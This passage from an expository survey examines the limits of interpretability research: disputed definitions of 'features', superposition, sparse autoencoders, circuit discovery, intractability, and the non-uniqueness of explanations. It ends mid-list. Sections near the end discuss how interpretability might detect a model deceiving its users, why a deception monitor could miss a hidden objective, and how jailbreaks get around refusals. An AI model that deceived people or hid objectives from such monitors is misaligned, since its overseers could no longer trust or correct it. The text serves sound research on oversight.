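# Limits of interpretability: undefined features, computational intractability, and methods that underperform simple baselines

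## Features, circuits and the tools used to find them

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process, so people can build one without learning how it reaches its answers. Safety researchers hope that examining a model's internals could reveal things its outputs don't show, especially deception. Three criticisms affect how far the results should be trusted. First, the field's basic unit, the "feature", has no agreed definition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities, calls satisfying formal definitions "elusive". Second, mathematical work, including *The Computational Complexity of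 Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025), shows that many questions about a network's parts take too much computation to answer in general. Third, the field's more elaborate methods often do worse than simple ones on the tasks that matter for safety.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. A layer's activations form a vector, so a layer of 512 neurons maps each input to a point in a 512-dimensional space.

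ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it the outputs of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token separately. If we ignore some rescaling, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so it makes sense to ask what one component contributed.

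Information in a network can be spread across neurons, so reading one neuron at a time can miss it. Suppose two neurons have activations (8, 7) and (3, 2) on two French sentences, and (7, 8) and (2, 3) on two English ones. No threshold on either neuron alone separates the languages, but subtracting the second activation from the first does, since the result is 1 for French and −1 for English. This subtraction projects the activation vector onto the direction (1, −1). A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and projecting an activation vector onto it means multiplying matching entries and adding the results to get a single number.

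Word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, provided an early real example: subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector that resembles "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) took such findings as a reason to think of features as directions. It also pointed out that in some vector spaces the individual coordinates have no special meaning. Rotating the axes of a word embedding and adjusting the next set of weights to match would produce a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. The residual stream is also such a space. Inside an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful but doesn't guarantee it.

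### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons do not mean one thing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, and Elhage and colleagues judged that in large language models a neuron with one clean meaning is the exception. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. ("Feature" here means, roughly, whatever inside a network stands for one property or concept; researchers hold competing definitions.)

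The smallest interesting case fits on paper. Take a layer with two dimensions and three features, A, B and C, and give each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. The dot product of each pair is −1/2. To store the features, the layer multiplies each arrow by that feature's strength and adds the results. To read feature A back, a later layer projects the sum onto A's arrow, and what it gets is A's strength minus half of B's and half of C's. The unwanted part is interference. ReLU can remove some of it:

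| Active features | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1/2 | 3/4, 0, −3/4 | 3/4, 0, 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is perfect when only one feature is active. When two are active, the weaker one can disappear from the reading, and three at equal strength cancel completely, leaving the layer in the same state as if none were active. The scheme therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If the features are independent, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs when each is active on 5% of them, and on half of inputs when each is active half the time. The example also produces polysemantic neurons. If the neurons are the plane's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and A's arrow lies along the horizontal axis, then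 the horizontal neuron changes with all three features and the vertical one changes with B and C.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. Their toy model is trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU at the end. In one experiment, it had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, as a pentagon. For three features of equal importance and sparsity, the best arrangement is the triangle above. Without the final ReLU, the network doesn't represent more features than it has dimensions, because interference always adds more error than representing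 an extra feature removes.

An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. This makes the superposition hypothesis attractive for large models. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for those models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

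### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition holds, an investigator needs a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard statistical tool for finding the main directions in data, cannot do this, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was one of the papers that brought the method to language models.

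The procedure starts with a large collection of activation vectors from one place in the model, recorded while it processes ordinary text. For each vector x, the SAE's encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc).

Each row of the matrix W_enc projects x onto one direction, the matching entry of b_enc shifts the result up or down, and ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. The resulting list z, whose entries are called latents, is longer than x. It was twice as long in some of the dictionaries that Cunningham and colleagues trained, and a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million latents. Many authors call latents "features", but Sharkey and colleagues note that "feature" already refers to several ideas, and researchers disagree about whether latents are the network's features.

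The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a latent's direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant vector. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the following loss small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from activating many latents, and λ sets how much accuracy it may give up to keep few active. The penalty uses a sum over the entries of z instead of the more natural count of active latents because training works by small adjustments, and a count does not respond to those. An SAE could lower this sum without becoming sparser by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate.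 Designers usually prevent this by fixing each column's length at 1.

In the triangle example, an SAE with three latents, along A, B and C, reconstructs an input containing only B with one latent at 1, for a penalty of λ. An SAE with four latents, one in each direction along the two axes, also reconstructs B perfectly, but it needs one latent at 0.5 and another at 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both dictionaries have zero squared error on this input, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty, which assumes that sparse descriptions are the right ones.

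The penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be active. Several later designs avoid this, including the top-k SAE, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

The directions a trained SAE produces have no names. To label a latent, a person or a language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes down what they have in common. The label is a guess about what makes the latent active, and it can be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions, then tested them by giving a language model only the description and having it predict the latent's activation on other text. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11,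 below the zero expected from random guesses.

### Probes, circuits and interventions

A linear probe starts with a property the investigator already cares about, such as whether a request is harmful. The investigator gathers inputs, labels each one for that property, records the network's activations and trains a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the labels from the activations. The classifier learns one direction and a threshold. If it predicts the labels well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but a probe alone cannot show whether the network uses that information.

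A network's computation forms a graph, with components such as neurons, attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block), MLPs or latents as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph proposed as the mechanism behind some behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is completing "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, or any other explanation, reproduces what the full network does.

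Researchers test such proposals by intervening on the model. In ablation, they replace a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and observe what changes. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was to lower the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model used the latent to write "let's". In patching, researchers replace an activation with its value from another input. Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on a version of the shop sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and stored the latents at one layer. They then ran the original sentence, set a few chosen latents to the stored values, let the model finish, and measured how close its predictions came to those of the Vanessa run. Patching latents brought the predictions equally close with fewer changes than patching principal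 components.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Researchers have used a direction in the residual stream to make a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a success does not mean the direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

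### What "too expensive" means

The claims about computational intractability concern interpretability queries, which are precisely stated questions about a network. One example is whether some circuit of at most 50 neurons gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. In a network of 1,000 neurons, there are about 10⁸⁵ sets of 50 to try. The theoretical question is whether there must be a faster method than trying every set.

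Computer scientists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. For an input of size 100, the cube is a million steps, while an algorithm that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps would in practice never finish. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time check can confirm a proposed solution. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Confirming a proposed list takes only 44,850 pair checks, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including the Facebook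 problem with the group's size allowed to vary.

NP-hardness is therefore strong evidence of difficulty if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. According to Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue in November 2026 that theorists had long considered a "warmup" for P ≠ NP itself. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave room for practical work. NP-hardness concerns methods that must be right on every possible input, and Fortnow observes that P ≠ NP could coexist with programs that do perfectly well on the problems people actually have. Trained networks might be among the easy cases, but that would have to be shown.

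### Baselines

A baseline is a method that is simpler or uses fewer resources, applied to the same task for comparison. Some baselines use only inputs and outputs, such as prompting the model with a question or having another model read the transcript. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents with the transcripts alone. Other baselines use the network's internals in simple ways, through linear probes, single neurons, principal components or random directions. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with several of these and found the latents far easier to interpret in early layers but barely any easier in the last.

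If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) performs worse than prompting on a task, the result gives no reason to look inside the model for that task. Performing worse than a linear probe is evidence only against the SAE, not against looking inside the model, because the probe also uses the model's internal activations.

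## What researchers mean by a feature

A "feature" is roughly whatever inside a network stands for one property or concept, but the term is ambiguous. A "Golden Gate Bridge feature" could be a direction in a network's activation space or the bridge itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the two using terms from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the vehicle stands for, such as a bridge, a curve or positive sentiment.

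Rival definitions of "feature" differ first of all in whether they start from the content a language model represents, such as its user's age, or from the vehicle that carries the content, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. A further question is what connects the two, for example why a given direction stands for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have looked for the answer in the inputs that activate the vehicle, in its effects on behaviour, and in a match between the relations among vehicles and the relations among the things they stand for.

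### Definitions that start from content

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that a model's activations encode. Given the token "dog", for example, a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers who use this definition know what to look for and can test for it with a linear probe.

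One weakness is that a network can encode a property without using it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BERT, an early transformer. A linear probe could read parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but its language modelling barely got worse when other researchers removed the information such probes rely on.

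The definition also depends on human concepts. Elhage and colleagues objected that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands, and that this structure would not count as a feature until someone understood it. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a variable that counts how many times some internal procedure has run. The variable has a clear function but matches nothing in the input or output, so a person who reads only the passages that activate it would struggle to name it. Familiar concepts can also be hard to divide into features. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether a network should represent "dog" and "greyhound" with separate features.

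Elhage and colleagues also considered dropping the requirement that humans can understand a feature and counting any function of the input as one. This definition is too broad because a quantity that adds "cat" to "car" would be as good a feature as "cat". Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, exclude such mixtures by requiring that a feature cannot be split into simpler factors. They compare features to the cells of an organism. But a cell's boundary is visible under a microscope, and their definition needs a comparable test of whether a feature can be split.

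Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature by reference to a different network, as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This definition covers properties that no human understands. It probably excludes "cat plus car", and it lets a small network have a feature even if all its neurons are polysemantic. But the evidence would have to come from a network nobody has trained, and the definition doesn't specify how large that network must be, what data it should learn from, or how many training runs have to agree. What counts as a feature could also change with the network's size. One network might devote a neuron to dogs, a larger one a neuron to each breed, and a vast one a neuron to every training example. Elhage and colleagues admitted that the definition is slightly circular, since researchers introduced features to explain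 what neurons represent. They were not attached to it and warned against settling on any definition too early.

### Definitions that start from the network

If a feature is a neuron, features are easy to find and count, since a layer of 512 neurons has 512 features. The standard objection is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, although researchers have recently reopened the question of how common these neurons are. The definition also fails in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special meaning.

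Defining a feature as a direction solves that problem and lets researchers use projection and steering. But even a plane contains infinitely many directions, and the definition specifies the form of a feature without identifying which directions are features. Joshi and colleagues accept this, counting any subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) as a feature and treating whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Their position is consistent, but it makes the statement that a model "has a feature" nearly uninformative.

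A third group of researchers, probably now the largest, uses "feature" for SAE latents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports using an SAE to extract "a large number of interpretable features" from a one-layer transformer. This usage gives researchers a finite list of features and a way to produce it, but it also makes the SAE's output correct by definition. If a feature is whatever an SAE returns, an SAE can never miss a feature or invent one, so researchers can't test how well it finds them.

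An example from Smith shows why that question matters. Suppose a layer represents coloured shapes using three colour directions and three shape directions, and every input has one colour and one shape. The network uses six directions, but a large dictionary could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and the usual SAE loss is lower for the nine. If the six directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a six-latent dictionary rebuilds a red circle by activating "red" and "circle" at 1 each, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A "red circle" latent points halfway between the red and circle directions and rebuilds the same input with a single activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries have zero squared error, so training favours the one that does not match how the network represents the shapes.

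Other researchers define a feature by what it does, as a node in a circuit. Smith's counting variable qualifies because it has a role in the computation. But Barez and colleagues allow the nodes of a circuit to be features themselves, which makes the definition circular. Which parts count as nodes also depends on the behaviour under study and on how finely the investigator divides the network.

One solution is to require that the nodes be the basic operations of the algorithm the network actually runs. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), reports that people in the field give roughly this definition when asked. The essay also shows how hard such operations are to find, even in a tiny network that adds numbers on a clock face. Researchers first found, by checking every possible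 input, that the network's MLP in effect multiplies sines and cosines. The essay's author then guessed that the neurons did this through the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with straight-line segments approximating the squares. Later work found that the MLP was approximating a trigonometric integral instead. The author knows of no confirmed basic operations outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

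### A definition that connects the two

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues defined a feature of a concept c as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction, a plane or a curved surface, whose activation predicts c and is causally relevant to it. This definition links the vehicle (the structure) to its content (the concept). An investigator has to show that the structure is active when c is present and that strengthening or suppressing it changes behaviour related to c. The part-of-speech information in BERT would pass the predictive test but seems to fail the causal one.

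This is the most usable of the definitions, but much of the difficulty now lies in defining "concept". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that remains identifiable across contexts. This doesn't resolve Smith's puzzle about dogs and greyhounds, because it doesn't settle whether "dog" is one distinct unit. A concept doesn't need a human description, so AlphaFold's unknown chemistry could count. But to show that a structure predicts a concept, an investigator must know which inputs contain it, which is impossible if nobody has identified the concept.

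Barez and colleagues also allow one concept to have several structures, so a direction that meets their definition is a feature of refusal but may not be the only one.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The 2026 definition leaves the shape of a feature open. The linear representation hypothesis fills it in with directions, and it comes in two strengths. In the weak form, as Smith puts it, networks represent some or many features as directions. In the strong form they represent all or nearly all features this way, and a layer's activation vector is approximately a weighted sum:

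h(x) ≈ Σ α_i φ_i

Here h(x) is the activation vector on input x, φ_i is the direction of feature i, and α_i is that feature's strength on x. An SAE's decoder has the same form apart from a constant, so an SAE can describe a network completely only if something close to the strong hypothesis is true.

There is plenty of evidence for the weak form. Linear probes can predict many properties, and steering along a single direction can change what a model does. These results provide little evidence for the strong form, because finding many directions does not show that there is nothing else to find. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, made this argument in a 2024 essay and later regretted its cautious title, writing that the essay should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. That hypothesis combines the strong linear hypothesis with the assumption that each direction has a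 single meaning people can understand. Barez and colleagues regard the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

The difference matters for safety because some plans rely on the strong form. One proposal, which Smith traces to Elhage and colleagues, is to check that every feature in a model is safe. If part of the model's computation does not take the form of directions, even a complete list of directions could omit something dangerous.

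Smith also raises the possibility that a network has knowledge for which it has no vehicle, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit knowledge. A chess program might always move its knights legally even though no part of it represents the rule about knights. The rule would only describe what many small circuits do together. Smith argues that some knowledge must be tacit, because a program that looked up an explicit rule would still have to apply it, and applying a rule can't always depend on looking up another one.

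Clear counterexamples to the strong form are hard to find because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers to be the features. A point on a circle looks like a counterexample if the feature is its angle, but its horizontal and vertical coordinates are each linear. A critic therefore has to show that the angle is the feature and the coordinates are not.

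### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) supplies the test for splitting that Bereska and Gavves's definition lacks. It treats a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which the feature is active. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Location might split into latitude and longitude, which are roughly independent. A feature for dog breeds splits because a dog of one breed is not also of another. Points spread evenly around a circle do not split. On any choice of axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent. No choice of axes puts a large share of the points at zero on one coordinate, so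 the two parts are usually active together. Real data never meet the conditions for splitting exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate came.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for candidates, but they looked for features in groups of latents rather than treating each latent as a feature. Two latents are enough to rebuild every point on a circle, but both would usually have to be active, so the sparsity penalty instead encourages many latents with similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Experiments that altered the activations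 of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that both models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

The result counts against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not against the claim that activations are sparse sums. Engels and colleagues propose keeping the sum and replacing each direction with a small subspace. They call the circles non-linear only in the sense that representing them takes more than one dimension.

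Later work casts doubt on the circle. If the feature is an angle, points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, perhaps late Monday night. Engels and colleagues had reported that mentioning a time of day shifts a weekday's representation towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points in between are meaningful, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved an early layer's activation around the curve in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each weekday and changed rapidly in between.

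In prompts that combined 22 clock hours with the seven days, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Within the plane, changing the hour moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the weekday about as far. When the model had to predict the hour of a train's departure, steering along the curve had almost no effect, but steering along a direction outside the plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours. Excerpts from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters, with empty space between them.

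Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven discrete states than like a continuous ring, so it is unclear whether they are one feature or seven. Seven features that never occur together can share a plane, much as five features formed a pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. If their directions are evenly spaced, each has a dot product of 0.62 with its nearest neighbours, so a later layer that subtracts 0.63 from every reading and applies ReLU would recover only the correct day. Described this way, the weekdays fit the strong linear hypothesis after all, but the description doesn't explain why they are in calendar order, the order that makes the circle useful for arithmetic. One circular feature and seven linear ones both fit much of the evidence, and the choice between them depends partly on how a feature is defined.

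### Codes that use magnitude

A more radical counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store what they have read in a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units, a standard kind of recurrent network, to memorize and repeat sequences of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in their state vectors, used magnitude to store the tokens instead of giving each token its own linear subspace, as the researchers had first expected.

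Decimal notation illustrates how this can work. In the number 352, the three digits lie on the same number line and differ only in scale. No fixed multiplication returns the middle digit, so a reader has to recognize the 3, subtract 300 and then read the 5. Csordás and colleagues call the networks' version an onion because any single direction cuts across several of its layers.

Networks with 128, 512 or 1,024 numbers in their state vectors learned a separate linear subspace for each position, as the linear hypothesis predicts, although Csordás and colleagues found that even these were compatible with onion-based mechanisms. The evidence therefore shows only that onion-based codes can arise in small, non-transformer networks trained on an artificial task. Still, ordinary training produced a code that researchers would miss with their usual experiments, which intervene only on linear representations.

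### Working without a definition

Many researchers think a definition can wait. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes the field as bottom-up work that studies small pieces without starting from a theory. This view has some historical support. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that people developed aeroplanes partly by trial and error, ahead of aerodynamic theory.

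*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel from neuroscience. Early researchers tried to explain how the brain recognizes objects through single cells that respond selectively, for example to faces. Later researchers studied patterns across many cells, and then how those patterns change over time. Nobody had to settle on the right unit in advance, and changing the unit led to more precise questions. Hu and colleagues recommend treating any proposed unit as a hypothesis that experiments can overturn.

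Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without insisting that one of these is the true level, and interpretability researchers could likewise choose whichever division helps them predict or control a model.

The Alignment Forum essay defends using "feature" loosely, with the example of a toy network that sorts objects into red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes. Someone who has tested it on twenty objects can describe it with two features (colour and shape), four (one for each kind of object) or twenty (one for each object). The four-feature description is useful even if the network internally computes colour and shape, because an investigator who confirms that the network treats all objects of the same kind alike needs to test only four cases. But the author warns that a description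 that uses different features from the network will probably fail to match the network's behaviour on new kinds of input.

These arguments work well for exploration and for narrow claims. "Subtracting this direction made the model refuse less often on these prompts" is true or false regardless of what a feature is. The historical examples are less reassuring, though, because in both cases a theory eventually arrived, and aerodynamic theory led to better aircraft. Interpretability does not yet have such a theory. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) write in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that the field lacks a theoretical framework to define features formally and to predict when they emerge. Simon and colleagues add that a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly.

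Safety claims often cover more than a particular set of prompts. Suppose a developer announces that a model has no feature for deceiving its users. If features are latents, this means only that no latent in one particular dictionary was labeled as related to deception. If they are directions, the claim is either false or meaningless, since every direction exists in the activation space. If they are properties to which a much larger network would devote a neuron, nobody can check the claim. Under the definition from Barez and colleagues, the developer would have to search every geometric structure in the model's activation spaces to support it.

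To support such an announcement, a definition would have to identify features independently of the method that searches for them, so that the method could be shown to have missed some. It would have to apply to the network in question rather than to a hypothetical larger one. It would also have to include a measure of how much of the computation the known features leave unexplained, because the unexplained part could contain a hidden objective. Finally, it would need a standard for deciding what a feature represents. A latent that is active on passages about lying might represent lies in fiction, the word "lie" or the model's own lies, and a deception monitor needs one that represents the model's own lies.

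Narrower claims need less evidence, as Joshi and colleagues illustrate with refusal. If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses, the intervention works under the conditions tested, though it may still fail against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals). A developer who claims to have removed a dangerous capability by deleting its feature needs stronger evidence, because a concept represented by several structures in the network can survive the loss of one.

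## Whether an explanation of a network is unique

Even if researchers agreed on what a feature is, two of them could apply the same standards to the same network and reach different explanations. Statisticians would call this a lack of identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for its parameters. Suppose a scientist assumes that y = a × b × x and observes that y is always six times x. The product of a and b must be 6, but a = 2 and b = 3 fit the data as well as a = 1 and b = 6, and more measurements of x and y won't distinguish them. To learn a and b separately, the scientist needs a different kind of evidence, such as a measurement of b × x at an intermediate stage, or a further assumption.

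In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only explanation of a given behaviour that meets the field's standards. Researchers rarely say they expect this, but they often write about discovering "the circuit" for a task. Joshi and colleagues use a weaker notion, in which the evidence may single out an equivalence class, a group of explanations that cannot be distinguished using that evidence. In the example, all pairs that multiply to 6 form such a class, and the scientist can still be sure of the product.

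### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues divide the field's methods into two strategies. In the first, an investigator looks for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and then interprets the circuit's parts. Investigators usually test the circuit by measuring its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. An interpretation assigns each neuron in the circuit a variable of some algorithm. It is consistent if, at every step, the values read from the neurons match those the algorithm computes.

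In the second strategy, the investigator proposes an algorithm and looks for activations that play the role of its variables. The investigator tests the proposal with interchange interventions, a form of patching carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the method with a small hand-built network. The network receives two pairs of numbers, each number 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" if the numbers are equal in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm computes one variable for whether the numbers in the first pair are equal and another for the second pair, then compares the two variables.

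The network's first layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The third and fourth neurons are both zero if the second pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. The later layers output zero for "yes" and a positive number for "no". The hypothesis under test is that the third and fourth neurons together hold the algorithm's second variable. The investigator picks a base input, 1100, and a source input, 0110, and moves the variable's value from the source run into the base run:

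| Run | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Source, 0110 | Pairs: different, different. Answer: yes | First layer: 0, 1, 1, 0. Answer: yes |
| Base, 1100 | Pairs: same, same. Answer: yes | First layer: 0, 0, 0, 0. Answer: yes |
| Base, with the second variable from the source | Pairs: same, different. Answer: no | First layer: 0, 0, 1, 0. Answer: no |

The network and the algorithm agree on an answer that neither input produces by itself. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of all base–source combinations for which they agree after the swap. It can show that the investigator chose the wrong location. For example, if the investigator had swapped only the third neuron, the test would have failed for the source 0101, because that input's mismatch shows up in the fourth neuron.

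### Counting explanations in tiny networks

Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies on networks small enough to check every candidate. The main task was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their example networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each. For the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible sub-network on its own, kept those with zero circuit error, and listed every consistent way to read the neurons as logic gates. For the algorithm-first strategy, they took formulas that compute XOR and searched for sets of neurons that gave perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They counted only minimal locations to avoid counting variants of the same one.

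| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms that aligned perfectly | 2 | 4 |
| Locations for those algorithms | 159 | 12 |

Each circuit in the first network had 535.8 interpretations on average. The second neuron in the second network's first hidden layer helps explain how a single circuit can have so many. It is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. A logic gate has only two values, so the investigator has to choose a threshold. The neuron represents "not both" at a threshold of 0.230 and "neither" at 0.693. Both readings can be extended to a consistent account of how the circuit computes XOR, and the investigator has further choices at later neurons. This circuit has 24 interpretations,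 even though it has only five neurons, including the output.

Some of the differences are superficial. Two of the four algorithms that aligned with the second network, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are the same calculation with each intermediate value negated, and they occupy the same neurons. The totals therefore overstate how much the explanations differ. But "not both" and "neither" are not negations of each other, so the explanations really do differ on what the neuron signals.

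When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for aligned algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are undercounts because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, and they never assigned one gate to several neurons.

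Changes to training helped only a little. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of aligned algorithms. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. It did not significantly change the algorithm-first results. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

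### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

In these experiments each variable had to occupy its own neurons. Larger trained networks tend to spread information across neurons, so researchers usually allow a change of coordinates before the test. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the pair-matching task fitted the algorithm above only after a rotation of its activation space. In this version of the test, researchers train an invertible function, called the alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then replace some of these coordinates with those from a source input, apply the inverse map and run the rest of the network.

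Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
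- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
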